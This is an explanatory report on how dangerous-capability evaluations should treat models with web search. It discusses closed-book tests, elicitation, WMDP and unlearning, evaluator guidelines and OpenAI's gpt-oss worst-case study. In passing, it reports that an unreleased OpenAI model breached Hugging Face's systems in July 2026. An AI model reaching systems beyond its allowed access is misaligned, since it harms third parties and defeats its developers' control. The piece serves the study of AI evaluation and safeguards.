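# Whether Retrieval-Augmented Models Should Be Credited with Capabilities They Can Only Look Up

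## How models look things up and how dangerous capabilities are tested

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model connected to a search tool or document collection it can use while answering. OpenAI and Anthropic now build web search into their main models. Both companies also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm, such as an attack with biological weapons or a cyberattack. A model with web search may pass such a test only because it found the information on a web page. Whether that success counts as the model's own capability is open to dispute. The dispute matters because developers use these results to decide which safeguards a model needs and when they can release it.

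### Knowledge in the weights

Training a language model means adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Facts end up in those numbers as a by-product. A model with no outside help can usually name the capital of France, even though it stores no sentences about France. The facts a model can state this way are its knowledge in the weights.

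The usual name for a test of such knowledge, "closed-book question answering", comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). The experimenters trained models with up to about 11 billion parameters to answer factual questions given only the question. Most earlier researchers had used open-book tests, in which they either gave the model an article containing the answer or let it fetch text from an outside source.

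The same model can score very differently on closed-book and open-book tests. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares the two for several sizes of a small language model called nanochat. Larger versions did better closed-book because they had memorised more of their training data. Every version improved sharply when given a passage containing the answer, though the relative gain was smaller for larger models. On one set of questions, the models scored higher with the passage that came with the question than with a passage from their own training data. The paper likens the first to an answer booklet and the second to a textbook. An open-book score therefore means little unless the reader knows which passage the model was given.

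Developers can even build a model that holds almost no facts and works from documents instead. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text for this purpose. The largest, with three billion parameters, scored 3.8% closed-book on LAMA, a test of factual recall, against 40.3% for a comparison model trained on ordinary text. A closed-book test would correctly show that such a model holds few facts, but would not measure what it can do when given documents.

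### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model and placing it in the model's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced a design that still illustrates the steps well.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the document collection into short passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a query, which in this design is another vector. A component called the retriever ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the query, commonly by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The system puts the top few passages into the model's input beside the question, and the model generates its answer from both. The model can also draw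 on knowledge in its weights, and Lewis and Perez intended the two sources to work together.

Answering this way leaves the weights unchanged. The system can use a newer passage as soon as someone adds it, and it loses a fact when someone deletes the passage containing it, unless training also stored that fact in the weights. *Retro-li* (2024), a later paper on small-scale retrieval, lists easy updating among the method's main advantages, since revising facts held only in the weights is difficult at best.

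The original design used a fixed collection, which *Retro-li* describes as a single copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into passages of 100 words. Testers can know exactly what text the model could have retrieved from a collection like that, but not from the open web, because its pages change and nobody has a full list of them.

Many current models also run the search themselves. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which the model chooses what to do at each step, rather than always retrieving first. It can write a search query, pick another source, check what came back, rewrite the query, or stop and answer. In the survey's notation, the system draws its action at step *t* from a distribution π<sub>θ</sub>(· | *q*, *h<sub>t</sub>*), where *q* is the task, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the record of earlier actions and their results, and θ denotes trained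 parameters, which in many of these systems are the language model's own.

Developers train models to search well, for instance by rewarding a correct answer after a series of searches. Even when a fact comes from a web page, the skill of searching for it and judging whether the page supports the answer comes at least partly from the model's weights. Saying that a model "only looked it up" can therefore describe a good deal of competence or very little.

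The current version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports tests from August 2026 on 783 harmless factual questions. All were about facts older than the models' training data, so a model could in principle have known every answer. Each model answered every question once with search off and once with search on. With search on, it could search up to twice per question but was not told to. With search, OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 75.5% correct to 90.7%, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 41.4% to 74.7%.

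The search tool also affected the score. On another 288 questions, whose answers had changed since training, GPT-5 got 71.4% right with its built-in search and 90.9% when a separate pipeline based on Google Search supplied the text. Most failures with the built-in tool came from poor queries and poor choice of sources, and relatively few from misreading the results. This shows that a score "with search" applies to a particular pairing of model and tool, although these short questions with short answers are very different from the multi-step work in a weapons or hacking scenario.

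### What a dangerous-capability evaluation asks

An ordinary benchmark tests whether a model can do a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as testing what a model enables a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. The primer pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and the actor's resources as a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, such as money, equipment, and trained staff, while a novice has few. A model may add rungs by supplying information or fixing errors, so the same model can create very different levels of risk depending on who uses it.

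The baseline is the set of resources that people are assumed to have without the model. Uplift is how much better they do at a task with the model than with that baseline. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to the existing risk. Uplift on a test is evidence about marginal risk but is not enough to determine it, since a person who writes a better plan may still lack the materials to carry it out.

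Direct tests of uplift are slow and expensive because they need human participants, so developers rely on cheaper substitutes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, describes automated tests that run on every model it covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. If a result needs confirming, OpenAI can add deeper studies, such as expert probing or laboratory trials. An internal group of company leaders then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, not only the test scores.

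### Elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its best performance through prompts, tools and further training. A dangerous-capability evaluation aims to come close to what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI therefore commits to testing with the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the software around a model that supplies tools and manages its steps). If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also try further training, because outsiders will be able to do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better technique after release.

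Testers do fall short of this. In an October 2024 entry in its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best. The company judged the risk of greatly underestimating the model's capabilities to be low. Both techniques are well known and inexpensive to run, so an outsider could easily have got better results from the model than its developer had.

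Web search doesn't fit neatly into this idea. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning adds no facts, so any improvement was in some sense already available in the model, whereas a search tool brings in new text. Testers can treat search as another way to draw out what the model can do, on the grounds that an attacker would certainly switch it on, or as an outside resource whose contribution they should subtract. Much of the disagreement over retrieval-augmented models is about which of these is right.

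### What crossing a threshold triggers

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define such thresholds. Crossing one calls for tighter security and deployment controls.

OpenAI uses two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" in a category such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development. At "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further work if it has not yet specified adequate ones. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is revising these rules.

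Anthropic has loosened its scaling policy over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not implement them. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed this substantially. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still maps capability thresholds to safeguards, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and does not promise to do alone.

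*Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It said Astra has this capability "with the right tools and access", so an assessment without tools might have produced a different result.

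### Four test conditions

Comparing the possible verdicts requires recording who did the task and what they used. Four conditions cover the cases that matter here. The table shows invented scores on 100 harmless tasks, such as tracing obscure historical records.

| Condition | Who does the tasks | Resources | Tasks solved (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model | Knowledge in the weights only | 30 |
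| B | Model | Web search | 70 |
| C | Person | Web search | 50 |
| D | Person | Web search and the model | 75 |

Suppose a developer sets an absolute threshold of 60 solved tasks. A model solves 30 on its own and 70 with search. Its weights are the same in both runs, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on whether the rules allow search.

Now suppose the developer instead sets an uplift threshold of 20 tasks, with a person using ordinary web search as the baseline. People solve 50 tasks with search (condition C) and 75 with search and the model (condition D). The uplift is 25, so the model crosses this threshold too. This result agrees with the one from condition B only because of the particular numbers in this example. If people with search alone had solved 60 tasks, the uplift would have been 15 and the model would have passed as safe on this measure, even though its own score with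 search would still have been 70.

The uplift figure is also less certain than the plain score. If each task counts as an independent trial, the score of 70 in condition B has a 95% margin of plus or minus 9 tasks or so, and the low end is just above 60. The gap between C and D has a margin of about 13, so the true uplift could be from roughly 12 to 38, a range that includes the threshold of 20. Differences in skill between participants would widen that range further. Kale's comparison of models with search on and off covers only conditions A and B, which, unlike C and D, can be run without human participants.

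Three views compete over which of these numbers should decide:

- Only unaided performance counts, so a model has a dangerous capability only if it can do the task from knowledge in its weights (condition A).
- Testers should give the model every tool an attacker could give it, web search included, and credit it with whatever it then achieves (condition B).
- Only the gain over ordinary search counts, so what matters is how much better people do with search and the model than with search alone (D minus C).

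## The view that only unaided performance counts

Supporters of condition A, the test without search, can accept that web search makes a model more useful to an attacker, but they deny that the model should be credited with the extra success.

### The case for closed-book testing

A test should measure the skill it names. An examiner who wants to know whether a student has learned anatomy takes the textbook away, because a student who has it could score well without having learned the subject. Suppose two models each solve 70 of the 100 invented tasks with search, but without it one solves 30 and the other 65. Testing them only with search would miss a difference that matters for safety. The second model can help someone who has no internet connection, without sending search requests that its developer could monitor or block.

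The strength of this argument depends on what the testers want to measure. They should take the documents away to test a model's knowledge of virology, but doing so makes a test of how much the model could help a novice worse, because the novice will have the documents. CSIS's definition of a dangerous-capability evaluation concerns what a model enables an actor to accomplish, so it is closer to measuring help to a novice.

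Closed-book results are also easier to repeat. Anyone with the same weights, questions and prompt should get nearly the same score next year. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that benchmarks (closed-ended questions with automatic grading) are the only evaluations that people can easily compare across companies and over time. A score with live search loses much of that advantage because the web changes and, as Kale's tests showed, the choice of search tool can change the score considerably.

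Testers can avoid this problem without banning retrieval by giving every model the same frozen document collection. This makes the test less realistic, because an attacker would use the live web, but anyone with a copy of the collection can repeat it. Repeatability is therefore a reason to avoid the open web in some tests, but a fairly weak reason to prefer condition A.

Another argument for this view concerns responsibility. A developer chooses what to train a model on but does not control what other people publish. If a model solved 55 tasks with search in January and 65 in June only because someone posted a good guide in between, a threshold of 60 would require the developer to add stronger safeguards to a model it had not changed. A closed-book score avoids this problem because it can change only if someone changes the model or the test.

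This argument has some force, but knowledge in the weights also began as other people's writing, and the developer is responsible for it because the developer could have excluded that writing from training. The developer also decides whether to connect a search tool and how well to train the model to use it. It seems hard to hold the developer responsible for its choice of training text but not for these decisions.

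### Block's stored conversations

The view that looked-up answers earn no credit is related to a well-known philosophical argument. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacked the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

Block imagined a machine that converses by teletype for up to an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle write down every one in which the machine's replies make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences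 and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour ends.

Block's machine gives only sensible replies, yet he concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. He compares it to a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until we learn his method. Block argues that a performance that echoes someone else's intelligence is misleading evidence about the performer's own.

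One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly calculates that with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is.

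*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, a good enough set of questions might reveal the machine's lack of intelligence without anyone checking how it produces its answers.

### Does a model with search resemble Block's machine?

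If a model is asked when a certain ship sank and copies the year from the first search result, most of the credit belongs to the search engine and whoever wrote the page. A model that sends the question to a human expert and passes on the reply is closer to the two-way radio in Block's example, which gives sensible answers only because an intelligent person is at the other end.

But the programmers of Block's machine have already written a complete reply to the exact conversation it is having, so it only has to match sentences. A model with search usually has no such reply to find. If someone asks it what became of a particular emigrant, it has to take steps that nobody wrote down in advance. It has to guess which archives might hold a record and write queries for them. It may find a passenger list and a parish register, work out that two spellings refer to the same man, and reject a third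 record because the birth year is wrong.

Block could set aside the size of the lookup table, but it matters a great deal here because the web is far too small to hold a finished answer to every task people can set. A model that succeeds at a task with no finished answer online must have done some of the work itself. How much it did varies by task, and a total score with search doesn't separate copied answers from the model's own work.

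Block's replies to his critics also give some support for crediting that work. One objection was that his reasoning would credit the intelligence of any machine to its designers. He answered that if designers give a machine general means of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then shows is its own. Skill in searching and judging sources looks more like those general means than like a stored reply.

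Block's argument also counts against some closed-book successes. He notes that a person could memorise replies in Chinese and hold a conversation without understanding the language. A model that recites a passage from its training data is in a similar position, even though it has looked nothing up. Block distinguishes working out an answer from repeating one, and a model can do either with search on or off. His argument is therefore doubtful support for condition A, under which the reciting model would get full credit and the model that traced the emigrant would get none.

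### What the WMDP benchmark measures

Researchers use closed-book tests for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the best-known examples, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The preprint describes 4,157 questions, while the conference version has 3,668. Of those 3,668, Ho and Berg give 1,273 for biology and 408 for chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity.

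Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after setting out how an attacker might proceed in each field. Publishing questions about the dangerous material itself would have helped attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to that material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. This is why the benchmark is called a "proxy". At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

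Li and colleagues tested the proxy with 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Each of the two models they used scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public set tracks more dangerous knowledge, at least for those models and for multiple-choice questions.

In the standard set-up, the model gets a question and four options, with no documents and no worked examples. Software takes whichever letter, A, B, C or D, the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would score 25%. In the preprint, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.6% on biology and 51.8% on cybersecurity.

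WMDP is especially useful for research on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Li and colleagues wanted developers to be able to remove hazardous knowledge before releasing a model to the public, so that a user who got past its refusals would learn little that was dangerous. A test that supplied documents would not show whether the knowledge was gone from the weights, since a model could answer correctly by reading them.

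Their own method lowered the score of Yi-34B, an openly available model, from 76.3% to 30.9% on the biology questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. Scores fell much more in neighbouring subjects. On MMLU's virology questions, the model's score dropped from 56.6% to 27.7%, barely above guessing.

A low score could also mean that the model still had the knowledge but no longer included it in its answers. To check, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance. The result was less durable for models with public weights, because further training could restore the knowledge.

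### What a WMDP score does not show

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that a high score doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. Ho and Berg take a similar view of biological benchmarks generally, and call good results "highly ambiguous". They also considered WMDP largely saturated by June 2025, meaning that leading models scored so high that the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing them.

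Li and colleagues list further limits. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model that has memorised a fact may do as well as one that understands it. The questions don't test whether a model would give a user timely help during a real attempt, and a fixed set of questions won't cover new threats. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning.

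A test taken without documents can also fail to measure the intended skill if its multiple-choice format rewards guessing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on the biology questions. A score in the forties may therefore reflect good guessing and little knowledge of biology. They made a stricter version by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

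Testers can also deal with copying by changing the questions. Li and colleagues suggest using papers published after a model's training data ends, or writing questions that are hard to search for. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried to make the questions in its Virology Capabilities Test impossible to find online. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If the answers really aren't online, testers could leave search on and still learn a good deal about the model's reasoning, though less about what it knows unaided.

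### The harmful user's point of view

The main objection to condition A is that someone planning an attack doesn't care whether the model remembered a fact or looked it up. Li and colleagues' inference from a low score holds only for a model working alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without hazardous text could still answer questions about it when given a passage containing the answer. An attacker with such a model and a search tool may be no worse off than one whose model learned the material in training.

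Ho and Berg raise a similar problem with ProtocolQA, a biology test whose makers insert errors into published laboratory protocols and ask models to spot them. Real attackers could get the correct protocol, so it is unclear how a good or bad score relates to the danger.

Defenders of condition A can reply that the objection comes from confusing evaluation, which measures the model, with risk assessment, which considers who will use the model, for what, and with which tools. Engineers test a car's brakes on a track even though accidents also depend on roads and drivers. Li and colleagues suggest a similar division when they propose that a model above some WMDP score could go on to a fuller evaluation, such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful help from the model) with biosecurity experts.

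A closed-book score is a poor way to choose which models get the fuller evaluation, because it misses models that know little but use documents well. With a threshold of 60 tasks, the experts would never evaluate the hypothetical model that solved 30 alone and 70 with search.

So the reply works only if the risk assessment goes ahead regardless of the closed-book score and the assessors turn search on. A developer that accepts both requirements can no longer claim that condition A should decide which safeguards a model needs. The developer can still use closed-book tests to check whether unlearning worked or to estimate what a model could do for someone who is offline.

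## The view that a model should be tested with every tool an attacker could give it

Supporters of condition B, the test with search, credit a model with whatever it achieves using an attacker's tools. If the danger comes from a person working with the model, they would count whatever the person and the model achieve together, which condition D tests.

### Harm comes from the whole system

If a model with search solves 70 of the 100 invented tasks, an attacker can use it to solve those 70, so the safeguards have to be good enough for that level of capability. The unaided score of 30 would be reassuring only if the developer could stop attackers from searching. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this to some extent, but one that has published the weights can't, because anyone can download the model and connect it to a search tool.

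Attackers may also have tools that nobody had built when the developer ran its tests. A 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how a Google security team combined OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with specialised debugging tools several months after the model's release. Scores on a cyberattack benchmark rose from roughly 5% to 25%, depending on the task, to between 75% and 100%.

The same post criticises OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, a model from September 2024. On a test about planning DNA experiments, o1-preview scored 39.4%, about halfway between random guessing (20%) and human experts (60%). The model lacked the specialised software the experts had, although OpenAI intended to let users connect such tools soon. The experts could also break each problem into parts, while the model had to answer in one go. A novice working with the model could have given it the parts one at a time, which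 is a reason to test condition D as well as B.

Tools don't always help, so a developer has to try them to find out. The US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models some DNA software and found better results on another biology task but no clear effect on this one.

A model with search can become more capable, and able to do more harm, just because someone else published a useful guide. That may be bad luck for the developer, but the developer still has to deal with the added risk.

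### The rules evaluators have written

The testing rule in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is close to condition B. OpenAI commits to testing with the strongest settings and best available scaffolds to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". The rule doesn't mention web search, but the best available scaffold for a task that depends on finding information would almost certainly include it.

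The rule requires testers to supply only the tools available to the attacker in their threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and with what resources. If that attacker is a novice with a laptop, the tests should include a web browser but not a state laboratory's private software. Two careful evaluators could follow the rule and still get different scores because they assumed different attackers.

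The framework also covers tools that become available later. It applies again when OpenAI changes an existing model's release significantly enough to make the earlier capability report out of date, for example by adding a major new feature. OpenAI also promises to reassess its evaluations as elicitation techniques improve.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework that OpenAI is now rewriting dates to 2023, and the company's models are approaching or crossing thresholds it first set out there. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave a new hacking model its highest rating that month.

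METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published more detailed example guidelines, under which testers give the model the best available scaffolding and tools, including at least a command line. METR expects AI companies to exceed this minimum, for instance with more advanced browsing tools. Testers then sort the model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. A "spurious" failure has a simple fix that works for nearly all tasks, so testers correct it or count the attempt as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, and it counts against the model if it remains after a serious effort to remove it.

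A failure caused by a missing fact can be spurious or real. If the model doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious, because a few lines added to every prompt would fix it. If it lacks a fact that matters only to one task, the failure is real, and testers shouldn't normally supply the fact. A model that finds the fact with its own browser hasn't failed, so the guidelines give credit for looking up such a fact but not for being told it. This makes sense if the attacker is a novice who wouldn't know which fact to supply, but less sense if the attacker is an expert. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

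The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also treats tools as part of elicitation. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes external tool access among the ways to improve a model after training, and calls for tests that uncover "the full range of what models can be used to achieve". In a separate account of its approach, AISI lists new tools, such as web search, and new third-party agent software as reasons to retest a released model. In October 2026 AISI announced tests of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, an attacker may not need anyone to supply those tools.

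### Lower bounds and sealed computers

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know that its capability is below the threshold. A test result treated as a lower bound can't establish this, since a model that completes "at least 55 tasks" might be able to complete 60. METR's answer is a safety margin, with testers declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that the margin is large enough to cover later gains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also treats test results as lower bounds. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because the company couldn't rule this out.

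Both answers require judgement about tools nobody has tried yet. A margin of five tasks would have been too small for GPT-4 Turbo, whose scores rose by at least 50 percentage points.

Testing with live tools can also be dangerous. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since the breach trained its frontier models without live internet access and, at the research stage, kept them in sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. But attackers face no such restriction, so testing with a frozen document collection instead would underestimate the model if the collection lacked a page that an attacker would find.

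### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI applied this approach to gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before releasing it in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how capable a determined attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

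For biology, Wallace and colleagues took a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions and trained it further with a web browser. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and let the model alternate between reasoning and browsing. The model could already use a browser, but they wanted it to browse better because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological-risk tests.

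They compared the result with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High level, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Four of the tests were OpenAI's standard or new biology evaluations. These covered practical knowledge that papers tend to leave out, errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA), long written answers about biological threats, and faults in laboratory protocols that experts had written for the test. SecureBio helped run four more tests.

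| Test | gpt-oss after training, against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher, by a statistically significant amount |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

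Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open-weight models but wouldn't advance it much. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models neither the further training nor the same tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. For "DeepSeek R1 with browsing" they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that they understood to be built on R1. The unequal treatment probably makes gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it was, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that the release added little, but it does make the study a poor guide to how dangerous the rivals were.

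The study is less convincing as an estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and a small set of training data, and they say more elaborate scaffolds or further training on biology texts might have raised the scores. The comparison with o3 is also reassuring only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly. Search did not produce all of the improvement, most of which Wallace and colleagues attribute to the browser and the end of refusals together.

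### Otto's notebook

Someone could still object that a search tool isn't part of the model, so what it finds can't be part of the model's knowledge. Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a way to answer this in *The Extended Mind* (1998), a paper about human thought. They imagined two people, Inga and Otto, who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address in it and goes.

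Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga. If Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. On this view, it doesn't matter that the information is outside his head. A supporter of condition B might say the same about a model and its documents.

But Clark and Chalmers counted information a person can look up as part of that person's mind only under certain conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. He has it with him constantly and rarely acts without it when it is relevant. He can easily find what he needs in it, and he trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary. Web search is easy to use, but a model may search only now and then, and it has never accepted most of what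 is on the web. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would usually fail their conditions. A small document collection that the model always consults and relies on would come much closer to meeting them.

The condition about trust doesn't suit safety testing. A model that relies on every page it finds would satisfy it better than one that compares sources and rejects the bad ones, yet the second model is more useful to an attacker. Other philosophers, including Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reject the conclusion about Otto, arguing that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. Safety testers don't have to settle this dispute, because a model with search can do the same harm whether or not search counts as part of its mind.

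### What a model would do if it tried

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried. They then work out what "trying" can mean for a language model.

This account explains why testers use models that don't refuse. A model that refuses to answer hasn't tried, so its failure is no evidence that it couldn't have succeeded. The account helps less with search, because we also need to know which tools the model has when it tries. A pianist without a piano can't play a sonata tonight however hard she tries, but in another sense she can play one. Similarly, the invented model would solve 30 tasks if it tried without search and 70 if it tried with search. To get from Harding and Sharadin's account to condition B, we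 also have to claim that the attacker's circumstances are the ones that matter, and that claim comes from the purpose of the test rather than from their definition.

The word "reliably" also needs care. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking-contest problems. Few people would call that reliable, but an attacker who can fail unnoticed may need to succeed only once.

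Harding and Sharadin also use their account to suggest fairer ways to compare models. If a fair comparison gives each model a similar chance to try, the gpt-oss study does not meet that standard.

### Would any model look dangerous with good enough tools?

If tools count, a tester could make almost any model look dangerous by connecting it to a much stronger model and telling it to forward every question. A weak model tested this way would score about as well as the strong one, but it would be silly to put strict safeguards on the weak model because of that.

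Testers can catch such cases by swapping the model. They keep the tools, tasks, time limits and any human participants the same, put a weaker model in place of the original, and run the test again. If *S*(*M*, *T*) is the score of model *M* with tools *T*, and *W* is the weaker model, then the result of the swap is

*S*(*M*, *T*) − *S*(*W*, *T*).

Suppose the original model solves 70 of 100 tasks with search. If a weaker model solves 25 with the same search tool, the original model contributes a great deal. If the weaker model solves 64, most of the score probably comes from the tool or from abilities that both models share. With 100 independent tasks per model, though, the 95% margin of error on that 6-point difference is about 13 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 700 tasks per model, although fewer are usually needed if both models get the same tasks and are compared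 task by task.

Kale's factual questions give a rough idea of what a swap can show. GPT-5 outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 by 34 points without search and by 16 points with it. Search made up for about half of the smaller model's disadvantage, but the choice of model still made a clear difference. Kale didn't design the comparison as a swap test, and differences between the search tools may account for some of the 16-point gap.

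METR already recommends something close to the swap. In its guidelines, it advises testers to run their whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and check that the score is reasonable. This is meant to find faults in the procedure, but the same run would also show how much of a new model's score an older model could achieve with the same tools.

The cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study also counts against the idea that tools make every model look dangerous. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to solve hacking-contest problems with a command line and a web browser, after blocking sites that held the solutions. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something helpful in only 4%. In simulated computer networks that required multiple steps, every model they tested scored 0% without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as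 poor use of time and giving up too soon, which a search tool doesn't fix. Those were 2025 models, and OpenAI has since rated newer ones Critical. Browsers and command lines were already available in 2025, so better models probably explain much of the change.

A system can be dangerous even if a swap test shows little difference between the models. If both models solve about 70 dangerous tasks with the same tool, an attacker can use either. Restricting only one model would then achieve little, and it may make more sense to restrict the tool or both models.

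The choice of weaker model also matters. If testers always compare a new model with the best one already available, each release may seem to add little risk even as the total risk grows. Wallace and colleagues warn about this for open-weight models and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Testers can guard against it by keeping one old model as a fixed reference and reporting the full score with tools alongside the difference.

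## The view that only the gain over ordinary search counts

If a model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can still use a search engine. Supporters of D minus C therefore credit a model only with how much more people achieve with the model and ordinary search than with search alone. In the invented example, people complete 50 tasks with search alone and 75 with both, so the model gets credit for 25, whatever it scores on its own.

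### What safeguards could prevent

Suppose a model gives a user a fact that also appears at the top of the search results. If its developer trained it to refuse, the user would read the web page instead. The refusal would inconvenience students and researchers and barely slow an attacker. If such answers pushed a model over a threshold, the developer would have to pay for safeguards that protected almost nobody.

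Policy documents also use this reasoning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to focus on risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar test from Amazon's safety framework, which bases its thresholds for weapons and hacking on whether a model gives material help beyond what public research and internet search already provide.

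The comparison also helps governments decide where to act. If people solve 70 dangerous tasks with search alone and the same number with the model added, restricting the model would not reduce the danger. Governments would do better to control something an attacker needs later, such as materials.

### A six-step framework

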